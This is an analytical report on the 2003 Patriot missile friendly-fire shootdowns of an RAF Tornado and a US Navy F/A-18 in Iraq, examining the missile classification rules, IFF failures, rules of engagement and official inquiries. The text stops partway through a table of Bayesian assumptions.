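# The 2003 Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns and the risk of the same error in every battery

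## How a Patriot battery works and what happened in Iraq in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles. It entered service in the early 1980s as an anti-aircraft weapon, and the Army later adapted it to shoot down missiles as well. During the US-led invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units shot down two aircraft from their own side, a Royal Air Force Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people aboard. The military calls such killings fratricide. In both cases the Patriot crews believed they were firing at an incoming missile.

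Dozens of Patriot batteries were in the region at the time. They shared a basic design, a family of software and a way of training, so a flaw in any of these might have led another crew to the same mistake. Judging how likely that was requires knowing what information reaches a battery and how that information leads to a decision to fire.

### The battery and its command post

Patriot units fight in battalions. The battery, or fire unit, is the smallest part of a battalion that can fight alone. A normal battalion has six batteries, according to a 1987 U.S. Army manual. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a handbook chapter from about 2000, describes the equipment. Each battery has one radar, one control station, a power plant, a set of radio masts and up to eight launchers. The radar, mounted on a semi-trailer, is a phased array, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning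 a dish. This one antenna searches the sky, follows targets and guides the battery's missiles. The launchers have no crew at the controls and receive commands from the control station by fibre-optic cable or radio.

The control station, a shelter on the back of a truck, holds the computer, the radios and the operators' consoles. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of slides for a Massachusetts Institute of Technology course, the two most important people there are a tactical control officer, who decides what a target is and whether to engage it, and a tactical control assistant, who helps read the display and fires the missile. Tim Carey, who ran the Patriot product line at its maker, Raytheon, told the Los Angeles Times for *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that in a busy battle both operators see the same display and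 confirm targets together. One operator can catch the other's mistake this way, but neither has a separate source of information.

A battalion command post, called the information and coordination central in official texts, links the batteries. It has two consoles, one for a tactical director and one for an assistant, and a panel between them shows the state of every battery in the battalion. The command post can exchange data with Air Force control centres, radar aircraft and ships. A battery cannot do this because, according to the U.S. Army handbook, its equipment handles only Patriot's internal data language, so it normally relies on the battalion for a wider picture of which aircraft are flying where.

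Above the battalion, authority in 2003 was split. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) states that a US-led air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's Patriot units. Batteries were often less well connected to this hierarchy than its formal structure suggested. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, wrote that a Patriot battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone", and that in some cases in Iraq even its link to the battalion was weak. This was true of the battery that shot down the Tornado, which reached its battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery because its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

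### From radar return to launch

A radar return is an echo from something in the beam. When echoes keep arriving in a pattern that fits one moving object, the computer opens a track, a running record of that object's position, height and speed. A track may mix up two objects or describe something that is not there.

The computer then classifies the track by type of object. It may be an aircraft, for example, or a tactical ballistic missile, which follows a high arc to a target on the ground, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself. Identification means determining whose object it is. The battery can send an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. The display marks each track as friendly, hostile or unknown. Classification and identification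 overlap, because the lack of an IFF reply was one of the features by which Patriot recognised a hostile missile, according to the Ministry of Defence.

The next step is the decision to engage. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes the cycle the Army intended, in which the radar and computer detect and classify objects, people add outside information and context, and the crew applies the rules of engagement, which govern when it may fire. The operating mode determines whether a human must approve the shot or can only stop it. Once the shot is approved, the computer sends a launch command to a launcher, the radar picks up the outgoing missile, and the battery steers it towards the target.

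All this happens fast. Bertuccelli's slides list about 20 seconds for detection, 10 to 60 seconds for checking and identifying the target, and another 20 seconds for choosing a launcher and loading data into the missile. An Iraqi Al Samoud missile spent three to four minutes in the air. These are a student's round numbers, but they fit the one firm figure in the official record, the roughly one minute that the crew that shot down the Tornado had to decide.

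The classification software used in 2003 followed rules that engineers had written in advance, and it did not learn from data or adapt during the war. Its behaviour also depended on tables of values loaded when a unit set up the system. In *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, a U.S. Army information paper from September 2003, staff at the air defence school listed "minimal" general knowledge of these tables and their effect on the air battle as a wartime problem.

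Batteries in Iraq fired two kinds of interceptor. The PAC-2 (Patriot Advanced Capability) explodes near its target and throws out fragments. Late in its flight, the ground radar illuminates the target and the missile relays the reflected signal to the battery, which keeps steering it. The newer PAC-3 carries a more accurate seeker of its own and destroys the target by hitting it. A launcher holds four PAC-2s or sixteen PAC-3s. On 24 March a coalition spokesperson wrongly told reporters that every Patriot fired so far had been a PAC-3. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported that crews had fired only four PAC-3s, at two Iraqi missiles, and that PAC-2s made most of the intercepts.

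### Patriot's task in the war

Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It "had no assigned air defense role", according to the Defense Science Board, though crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. A crew that followed its orders could therefore fire on an aircraft only if it mistook the aircraft for a missile. The Los Angeles Times noted that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war.

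Coalition air forces flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of major combat, while Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The board rounded this to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. It rated eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, while the Army announced all nine as successes. Theodore Postol, a physicist who had challenged the Army's claims for Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, told the Los Angeles Times that he would believe the new claims when he saw the data. He had some reason for doubt, because the Army had first claimed 45 Scud intercepts in 1991 and later cut the number to 24.

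Sources disagree on the number of batteries. One passage of the Defense Science Board's summary gives up to 40 American units and 22 from four allied nations, for a total of up to 62, while another passage gives 60. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists 41 active-duty Army batteries and 13 coalition batteries, or 54 in all. Nobody has publicly reconciled these counts, which may reflect different dates or different views of which allied units were part of the operation. About 60 is a reasonable working figure.

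Patriot's fratricide rate looks much higher as a share of engagements than as a share of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted 11 engagements by US units, of which two were fratricides, a rate of 18 percent. The Defense Science Board compared the same two shootdowns with 41,000 sorties and 60 units, and estimated that Patriot's possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. Neither number gives the probability that a different battery would have held its fire when faced with the same track.

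### The three incidents

The Tornado was shot down first, at 2348 GMT on 22 March (0248 on 23 March in Kuwait; sources use both dates). It was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base and had just begun its descent when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. An IFF query brought no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, and their missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Barry Main and David Rhys Williams.

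On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired a HARM anti-radiation missile, which hit the radar. Nobody was hurt, and the battery did not launch. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the crew had taken cover and left the system on automatic, and that the radar had wrongly marked the aircraft as an enemy. According to the Defense Science Board, the attack happened because the battery was believed to be an enemy missile site.

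On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Operators at two Patriot batteries and at the battalion command post all concluded that they were watching an Iraqi missile, an error Hawley later traced to a false track. Operators fired two Patriot missiles, killing Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, in his F/A-18C. UPI (2003) reported that White had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns in his last e-mail home. The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and according to Hawley no battery launched again during the campaign.

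The F-16 incident probably happened on Monday 24 March. A US Central Command spokesman, quoted on Tuesday 25 March in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, said it happened on Monday, and an unnamed defence official told Agence France-Presse the same, in a report that Dawn published as *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003). Bertuccelli's slides have 25 March, which is probably the date of the announcement. 24 March fits both SpaceNews, which put the incident two days after the Tornado shootdown, and other outlets, which put it one day after, because the Tornado was shot down on 22 March by GMT and 23 March by Kuwaiti time.

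Accounts differ on how badly the radar was damaged. The Central Command spokesman called it damaged. The official quoted by Agence France-Presse described the strike as "knocking out" the radar and said the crew escaped because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery. *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces -- Again* (2003) quotes The Washington Post as reporting that the radar's dish was destroyed, though a Patriot radar has no dish. The accounts agree that the missile struck the radar, and most imply that it stopped working. It is unclear whether the Army could repair it.

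Other allied crews shared the F-16 pilot's alarm. Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, which the website Trench Art quotes in an article on the F-16 incident, describes "more than a few" crews who found a Patriot radar locked on to them, manoeuvred hard, and called radar aircraft to have the lock broken. A lock falls short of a launch and does not prove that the computer had classified the aircraft as a missile, but these accounts suggest that Patriot's problems with friendly aircraft extended well beyond the two batteries that people remember.

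### The public record

Most of what is known about the Tornado shootdown comes from the Ministry of Defence's six-page summary of the RAF board of inquiry, issued in May 2004. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses, and it worked alongside the US Army's investigators. The summary is the most detailed official account of either shootdown, but the ministry printed only five of the board's twelve recommendations and described the missile-classification criteria as "very broad" without printing them.

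US Central Command, which ran the war, issued short findings on the Tornado in the same month. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from the American Forces Press Service, reports that Central Command attributed the misidentification to a failure in the aircraft's IFF transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board agreed that the IFF had failed but listed this as one of several contributory factors, including the Patriot criteria, the rules of engagement and the training.

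The F/A-18 findings took longer to appear. Central Command released a summary on the evening of 10 December 2004, more than 20 months after White's death, following a review ordered by its commander, General John Abizaid. The summary explained how the two batteries and the command post had reinforced one another's belief that they were tracking a missile but, as The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) pointed out, not why the operators had been fooled initially. The Army announced the same day that Central Command had finished its investigations and posted the results. The announcement seems to cover the F-16 incident as well, but public knowledge of that incident still rests mainly on what spokesmen and reporters said in 2003.

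The Defense Science Board's task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004. Its full report is classified, but a public summary dated January 2005 contains about three pages of findings. An appendix lists the briefings the task force received, which gives a sense of how much material is not public. Briefings came from an Army Inspector General investigation, an Air Force friendly-fire investigation, the Center for Naval Analyses and Raytheon. In March 2004 the task force also received an "additional assessment" of the F/A-18 shootdown.

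In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to examine the human side of the shootdowns. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the work. His team read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train. The team briefed Vane that October and published technical reports in 2005 and 2006. Hawley later wrote the 2007 retrospective and the more personal 2017 essay.

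Any account of 2003 relies heavily on these studies, and they need to be read with care. Hawley had seen classified findings and quotes phrases from them that outsiders cannot check. The laboratory mainly studied the training, design and habits that led up to the incidents, because Vane had not asked for another reconstruction of them. Hawley was also not a neutral newcomer, having warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. None of this makes the account wrong, but it is the only detailed public account of several technical points about the F/A-18.

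The reports of the US boards of inquiry were still classified when Hawley wrote in 2007. The British and Defense Science Board summaries do not include the software's numerical thresholds or the recorded track data, although a Patriot control station has a built-in data recorder. Even full access might not answer every question, since the Defense Science Board, whose members received the classified briefings, wrote that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

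## The classification rule that took a Tornado for a missile

The decision to fire a Patriot missile depends on separate questions, which Hawley's diagram of the decision cycle lists as "What is it?", "Whose is it?" and "Engage?". Classification covers only the first, so even a correct classification does not establish whose object it is or whether the crew should fire.

A correct classification would probably have saved the Tornado even without an IFF reply. The display would have shown an unknown aircraft, which the crew's orders gave them no reason to shoot. But the crew could fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and would naturally assume that one flying at their radar was hostile. That assumption was unsafe, because the only anti-radiation missile known to have hit a Patriot radar in this war came from the American F-16 on 24 March.

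In practice, Patriot's classification of an aircraft depended partly on whether it had been identified. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarised, concluded that a reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the classification as well as the shot. The transponder's silence therefore left the Tornado unidentified and also helped to put it in the wrong category. Official language blurs the distinction between the two. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, said in a written statement to Parliament that the battery "misidentified" the Tornado as a hostile anti-radiation missile. Strictly, this was an error of classification, which a failure of identification had made possible.

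### A rule wide enough for every missile

A rule based on flight profile classifies a distant object by its track, because Patriot's radar does not give the crew a picture of it. The rule sets limits on values such as speed, height, direction and rate of descent. If a track falls within all the limits and meets any other conditions, the system gives it the rule's label.

The Ministry of Defence says only that Patriot recognised hostile missiles by "their flight profile and other characteristics", including the lack of an IFF reply. An article on the shootdown in The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, is more specific, listing speed, range, altitude, angle of descent and the fact that the aircraft was flying as one of a pair. The list is plausible, but the official summary does not confirm it, and it is hard to see how flying in a pair could have made the Tornado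 look more like a missile.

An anti-radiation missile flies fast and dives towards the radar. Missile models differ in speed and dive angle, so a rule meant to catch all of them must cover the full range of both. If the software sets each limit separately, the rule will also cover combinations that no real missile flies. For example, limits wide enough for both a slow missile in a shallow dive and a fast one in a steep dive will also match a slow object in a steep dive.

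A jet returning to an airfield can easily fall within such limits. It is fast and losing height, and if a battery stands near the approach, it will fly towards the radar for a while. McCarthy's master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 2013), describes the Tornado as making a combat landing, in which a pilot stays high until close to the airfield and then dives towards the runway. The British summary does not use that term, but it states that the aircraft followed the coalition's published speed and height procedures for Ali Al Salem and that its flight profile met the missile criteria as it began to descend.

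The criteria were broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. McCarthy explains that the Army stations Patriot units around the world, so they need to recognise many missiles with different flight characteristics. A general rule also offers some protection against bad intelligence. A Patriot battery shot down the Tornado in the first days of the war, when, according to The Cove, the coalition did not know what Iraq could do with its manned aircraft.

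The board did not accept this as sufficient reason. It thought the limits should have been "much tauter" and fitted to the threat Iraq was known to pose, and it counted the generic criteria among the causes of the accident. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war. Nobody could have known that on 22 March, but the board's argument does not depend on it. Criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have would still have covered fewer types than criteria based on every missile in the world.

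It is less clear who could have narrowed the rule, and when. McCarthy argues that the battalion could have narrowed it during the deployment. Normally the battalion would have sent details of the local threat over its data link. Without that link, it could have radioed instructions, and the crew could have typed new limits into the control station's tables. If this is right, the Army could have tightened the criteria without waiting for new software. Some evidence supports McCarthy's argument, including the air defence school's complaint that units knew too little about Patriot's tables, and a briefing on "software tabs" that the Defense Science Board received in April 2004. But McCarthy relied mainly on the British summary and the Defense Science Board's, and neither states that a crew could change these limits in the field.

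Hawley calls fixed rules of this kind "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Mistakes about tracks are more likely in the cluttered lower airspace where Patriot works than at the edge of space, where an earlier American missile defence system, Safeguard, was meant to fight. Operational tests had already exposed misclassification problems before 2003, according to Hawley's 2007 retrospective.

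### The engagement, step by step

On the night of 22 March, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles, several of which Iraq fired at Kuwait during the war. The Tornado followed its leader into Kuwaiti airspace and began to descend. The battery's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards the crew. The battery sent an IFF query and received no answer, most likely because a power failure that the airmen could not detect had disabled the Tornado's transponder.

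The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired in self-defence, launching a single missile, according to The Cove. It struck the Tornado at 17,938 feet, before either airman had begun to eject.

Press and secondary accounts add figures that are hard to reconcile. The Times reports that the Tornado began its descent from 23,000 feet and was about 16 miles from the battery, "one minute's flying time", when the missile hit. Covering 16 miles in a minute would require 960 miles per hour, which is well above the speed of sound and unlikely for a jet on a published approach. At a more ordinary 500 miles per hour, it would take about two minutes. The newspaper may have combined the aircraft's distance with the minute the crew had to decide. The distance is also uncertain, because BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) gives 16 miles as the distance to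 the air base.

According to The Cove, three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. The board's figure of one minute is compatible with this if it covers only the crew's decision and leaves out the Patriot missile's flight and perhaps some of the checking beforehand.

The same figures give a rough idea of how shallow a descent could meet the criteria. The Tornado lost about 5,000 feet between 23,000 feet and the point of impact. At 500 miles per hour, its path would have been about two degrees below the horizontal if the descent took three minutes, and a little under seven degrees if it took one. The calculation uses a newspaper's altitude and an assumed speed, so it cannot establish the criteria's limits, but it fits the board's description of them as very broad.

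The board believed that if the crew had waited, the Tornado "would probably have been reclassified as its flight path changed". The computer keeps measuring a track and can change its classification. A landing aircraft must eventually level off or turn to line up with its runway, while a missile homing on the radar would have kept coming. A few more seconds of tracking could therefore have distinguished the two better than any information the crew had.

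Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer, makes the same case for a deliberate pause in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* and adds that it might have given the crew time to check the track by other means. Shukla supports this by saying that no anti-radiation missile threat was expected in the region. This claim goes further than the board, which wrote of a "known threat from Iraq" without saying what it was.

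To the crew in the control station, waiting looked dangerous. If the symbol was right, each second brought the incoming missile closer and left less time to intercept it, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and engage early. The published summary does not give the last moment at which they could have fired and still protected themselves, so nobody outside the inquiry can tell how much of the minute they could safely have waited. They may also have been able to stop the Patriot missile after launch, since Hawley's diagram shows that an operator can abort one in flight, but they would have needed some reason to doubt the symbol.

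### Missed missiles and false alarms

Any rule that sorts tracks by flight path can miss a real missile or raise a false alarm over something else. Widening the rule's limits reduces the misses but increases the false alarms. How much this matters depends on how many missiles and friendly aircraft are in the sky.

The numbers in this example are invented. A wide classification rule catches 99 percent of anti-radiation missiles, but one friendly flight in 20 fits its limits at some point. One friendly flight in 50 fails to answer IFF. If these two events are independent, one friendly flight in 1,000 meets both conditions and appears on the display as a missile. A tight rule catches only 90 percent of missiles, but only one friendly flight in 2,000 fits its limits. With the same rate of IFF failure, one friendly flight in 100,000 appears as a missile.

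| Situation | Rule | Missiles caught | Missiles missed | Friendly flights shown as missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 missiles, 40,000 friendly flights | Wide | 9.9 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 10 missiles, 40,000 friendly flights | Tight | 9 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 500 missiles, 1,000 friendly flights | Wide | 495 | 5 | 1 |
| 500 missiles, 1,000 friendly flights | Tight | 450 | 50 | 0.01 |

When there are few missiles and many friendly flights, the wide rule produces about 50 missile warnings, 40 of them for friendly aircraft, even though it classifies 999 of every 1,000 friendly flights correctly. Under heavy attack, the same rule looks sensible because it stops 45 more missiles than the tight rule, with only one false alarm.

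Iraq in 2003 was an extreme case of the first situation. The coalition flew some 41,000 sorties and, if The Times is right, there were no Iraqi anti-radiation missiles, so any warning of one was false. The Defense Science Board made a similar point about Patriot as a whole, saying that its largely automatic operation would be needed against heavy missile attacks but was "a poor match to the conditions" of a war with thousands of friendly flights for each enemy missile.

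The real error rates are not public. Only one aircraft is known to have been lost because Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, far fewer than the 40 false alarms in the example. Either such misclassifications were much rarer, or most were corrected before anyone fired. The second possibility matters for judging other batteries, but no published source gives the number of false alarms that ended without a shot.

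A missed anti-radiation missile can destroy a battery's only radar and leave the troops behind it open to ballistic missiles, while a false alarm can kill an aircrew. A commander might reasonably accept some false alarms to protect the radar, as long as a later check stops most of them from leading to a launch. Fitting the rule to the missiles an enemy actually has can prevent many false alarms while missing few real threats, which was the board's argument for tighter criteria. This works only if the intelligence is good and stays current, so The Cove recommends constant monitoring and refinement.

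### Self-defence rules that relied on the label

The rules of engagement could have provided that later check. The board found that they "were not robust enough" to prevent a friendly aircraft from being classified as an anti-radiation missile and then engaged in self-defence. Rules for the crew cannot stop a computer from misclassifying a track, but they could have required more evidence than the classification before the crew fired.

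The crew had two pieces of evidence, the missile symbol and the missing IFF reply. These were not independent, though they may have seemed so, because the software already used a missing reply in deciding what was a missile. When the crew treated the missing reply as a check on the symbol, they counted it twice. A rule requiring separate evidence, such as a second look at the flight path or a report from another radar, would have tested the classification. No such requirement appears in the published findings.

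The ordinary restrictions on firing did not protect the Tornado. According to The Cove, the battery was under "Weapons Tight", an order that lets a crew fire only at targets identified as hostile. The Tornado counted as hostile once it met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so the order allowed the crew to fire. The crew also had the right to fire in self-defence regardless of the order.

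Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, argued in the Los Angeles Times that if the Patriots could not tell a missile from an aircraft, they needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement". He also asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the skies. The crew would have answered that they were shooting at a missile. His underlying point still holds, because when a classifier confuses the two, permission to fire at missiles in effect permits firing at some aircraft.

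Stricter rules would have carried a risk, because a crew may lose its radar while it looks for more evidence. This crew had about a minute to look and very few sources to check.

### A battery without the wider air picture

The British summary describes the battery as operating autonomously, in the sense that it was poorly connected to headquarters, not that the machine fired by itself. The crew's own communications equipment was still in transit, so they had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links to the battalion.

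The crew therefore lacked what the board called the widest possible picture of the surrounding airspace. The board thought that a better picture would have made a crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The missing links may also have contributed to the battery's difficulty in getting the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Cove adds that the lead Tornado's IFF was working. Someone who knew that two aircraft were returning together, and could see one of them responding to IFF, would have had good reason to doubt that the object behind it was an Iraqi missile. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working and might have identified the leader as a friend, but the published accounts do not say whether it did.

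McCarthy doubts that the radio relay could have helped once the symbol appeared, because messages took too long to pass through the neighbouring battery and back. This is probably right, and it makes the lack of a data link more serious. With a live picture of friendly flights, the crew would already have known about the returning pair when the symbol appeared. Without one, they had to ask over a relayed voice channel, with hardly any time to get an answer.

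The Army let the battery operate in this condition because troops needed protection from the ballistic missiles Iraq was firing at Kuwait, which is understandable. McCarthy recommends that the Army reconsider that choice for any theatre where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats, because a battery with only one way to identify aircraft has no backup when it fails.

The risk also depended on where the battery was. BBC News reported that at the inquest in October 2006 the coroner, Andrew Walker, called the deaths "entirely avoidable" and criticised the siting of an autonomous battery so close to a busy flight path. The RAF board said the Tornado might have taken a different route if the planners who wrote the return procedures had allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries and the range of their missiles. It blamed a breakdown in planning and communication, although the air and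 land headquarters each had liaison staff.

Accounts differ on the battery's position. The Times places it on the Kuwait-Iraq border, the Los Angeles Times says it was protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait, and McCarthy puts it near Camp Doha, perhaps because the land commander had his headquarters there. The British summary gives no position, so outsiders cannot work out the angle at which the Tornado approached the radar.

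The missing equipment would have given the crew a better but still incomplete picture. The Defense Science Board found a general lack of shared awareness among the main American air defence systems, including Patriot, the Air Force's AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's ship-based Aegis system. Its task force wrote that the links, the means of matching tracks from different sensors and the overall design for sharing information were "simply not there". People had tended to assume that these systems routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks, so that everyone knew when two radars were following the same object.

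Matching tracks was a separate problem from the radio links, as the F/A-18 case illustrates. CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses US military operations, reports that an early-warning aircraft was tracking the two Navy jets and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but it classified them as unknown and did not connect its tracks with the early-warning aircraft's report, so the correct identification did not protect them. The Tornado battery was unusually isolated, but a fully equipped battery could also miss information already available from other radars.

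### "Perceived self-defense" and the longer list of causes

US Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder and cleared the Patriot crew of negligence. Its investigation board found that the crew fired "in perceived self-defense" and followed procedures and rules of engagement. The American Forces Press Service reported that nobody had faced charges or discipline.

The RAF board agreed that the Patriot crew had complied with the rules, but it considered those rules part of the problem. The contributory factors it listed were the missile classification criteria, the rules of engagement, Patriot firing doctrine and crew training, the battery's autonomous operation, Patriot IFF procedures, the Tornado's faulty IFF, aircraft routing and airspace control, and the orders and instructions given to aircrew. Most of these concern Patriot and how the Army used it, and only one concerns the aircraft's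 own equipment.

The two findings can both be true because they address different questions. Whether a crew was negligent depends on what a reasonable crew would have done with the same orders, training and display. Central Command concluded that this crew had done what the Army expected. But if a crew can follow every procedure and still kill two friendly airmen, the procedures need explaining, and Central Command's announcement did not explain them. This omission does not show that the American investigators ignored the point, since their full report was not published and the Defense Science Board later publicly criticised Patriot's operating philosophy.

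The board did not rank the factors it identified, and press reports emphasised different ones. The Times called the IFF failure the "fundamental flaw", while Flight International (2004) picked out the classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training. The board's findings give a reason to put the IFF failure first, since a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. But transponders fail, and the coalition knew this, because it had written procedures for aircraft that had lost their IFF. A defence in which one silent transponder can lead to a false missile warning, and the crew may then fire on that warning, has too little margin for a fault its planners had foreseen.

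Flight International also quotes the Ministry of Defence as calling the circumstances "unique". The word is fair for the whole combination of an aircraft with a hidden IFF fault flying towards a battery that was waiting for its radios, but it does not fit the classification criteria, which the board itself called generic.

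## What a missing identification signal does and does not show

The Patriot battery queried the Tornado and received no reply, and the crew took this as evidence that the missile symbol was correct. The strength of this evidence depends on how an IFF exchange works and how often it fails with friendly aircraft.

### Query and reply

An IFF exchange needs working equipment at both ends. A ground interrogator sends a coded query in the direction of the radar beam. A transponder on the aircraft receives it and, if the code is valid, transmits a reply in all directions on a second frequency. The interrogator matches the reply to the track along the beam. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the signals pulse by pulse. A Mode 1 query is two pulses three microseconds apart. A Mode 4 query has four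 timing pulses followed by up to 32 more, which carry an encrypted message showing that the sender is friendly. The transponder answers a valid message with three pulses and ignores an invalid one.

Ignoring invalid queries stops an enemy from tricking friendly aircraft into giving away their positions. It also means that a friendly aircraft will not reply to a friendly battery loaded with a different code.

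A correct Mode 4 reply is strong evidence of a friend, because an enemy would have to obtain, copy or guess the code. Silence has many possible causes. A missile carries no transponder, and an enemy aircraft has no valid code. But a friendly transponder may be broken or wrongly coded, jamming may drown out the exchange, or the pilot may have switched the transponder off. Several pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had turned theirs off when they entered enemy airspace over Vietnam, and others had done so more recently near potentially hostile forces around the Mediterranean. They feared that a query, even a friendly one, would reveal them. *Avoiding Fratricide*, another chapter of the office's report, states that a reply shows that a target is friendly but that the lack of one does not show that it is hostile.

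Rules of engagement therefore have to specify how a crew treats an object that does not answer. According to the same chapter, an aircraft approaching a US aircraft carrier during hostilities had to prove that it was friendly, or at least harmless, because a single attacker could disable the ship, while forces defending a wide area in several layers could assume that an unknown aircraft might be friendly, since another layer could engage it later. The Patriot crew's orders for unknown aircraft were closer to those of a layered defense. Once the missile symbol appeared, the crew were in a position like the carrier's, with their own radar apparently under attack, and the lack of a reply now looked like a reason to shoot.

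### The faults on both sides

The Tornado's ground crew checked its IFF before engine start and found it working, though they tested only Mode 4, as the procedure required. An RAF Regiment unit with Rapier anti-aircraft missiles regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, and it did not report this one or log a fault. Yet the board of inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado responded to any IFF query during the mission, according to the Ministry of Defence. The published findings do not establish whether the transponder failed soon after take-off or the Rapier unit did not query this aircraft.

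The board ruled out external damage. It also concluded that the navigator had not switched the IFF off, by accident or on purpose, and there was evidence that he had checked the switches at the right times. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure. Investigators found that certain power failures might produce no warning in the cockpit, so the switches could be in the correct positions while the transponder was not working.

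The coalition's procedure for aircraft with failed IFF could help only a crew that knew its IFF had failed. Main and Williams did not know, so they flew the normal return. Even a crew that knew might have struggled, because the board found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading and counted them as a separate contributory factor.

In an appeal for witnesses below The Cove's article, the website WatchAreWe.com alleges that engineers had not fully resolved an IFF fault on this Tornado before it deployed. This is possible, since an intermittent fault could pass a ground check, but the allegation is unverified and the appeal reproduces none of the documents it mentions.

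The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked throughout the engagement, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes, so the battery had no second way to recognise coalition aircraft. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely.

How much a Mode 1 query would have helped depends on what had failed in the Tornado. A Mode 1 reply could have saved the aircraft if the power failure affected only the encrypted part of the transponder, but there would have been no reply if it disabled the whole transponder. The lack of evidence for any reply during the mission suggests, but does not prove, a complete failure. Mode 1 is unencrypted, so an enemy pilot might imitate a reply, but that would hardly have mattered here because the crew needed to tell an aircraft from a missile, and a missile would not have replied.

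According to The Cove, the battery queried the track again before firing. Repeating a query is useful when interference or bad timing has spoiled the first exchange, but it provides almost no new information about a transponder without power, which will never answer.

### Mode 4's record

The Tornado's fault was one case of a wider weakness. The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the war and that this was "not exactly a surprise", because many training exercises had shown the same problem. Its task force was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support for a lasting fix.

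The public summary gives no failure rate and does not distinguish broken transponders from wrong codes, faulty interrogators or user mistakes. The task force recommended that the Pentagon "find and fix" the problem or problems, which suggests the task force did not think the causes were fully understood.

Some of the weaknesses had been public for a decade. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment described a cumbersome process for changing codes, in which people set the values mechanically from printed keys. Military users considered the equipment easy to jam. The Pentagon had been developing a replacement, the Mark XV, but cancelled it in December 1990 because of its complexity and cost. At least 17,000 sets would have been needed.

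In a remark reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon testing chief, suggested that IFF was neglected because officials did not give it the importance they gave large, visible weapons programmes. Each service also had little incentive to pay for new sets before the others did, because a question-and-answer system brings little benefit until nearly every aircraft and battery has it.

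### How far silence should change the odds

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Its odds form takes the odds of one explanation against another before the evidence arrives and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true divided by its probability if the second is true.

Here the two explanations are that a track is a missile or that it is a friendly aircraft, and the evidence is a missing IFF reply. The example needs these assumptions:

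| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly flights | 41,000 | Sorties in the 30 days of major combat |
| Missiles | 9 | Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged |
| Chance that a friendly aircraft fails to reply | 5% | Invented; the real rate is not public |
| Chance that a missile fails to reply | 100% | A missile carries no transponder |
| Tracks and queries | One track per flight or missile, queried once | Simplification |
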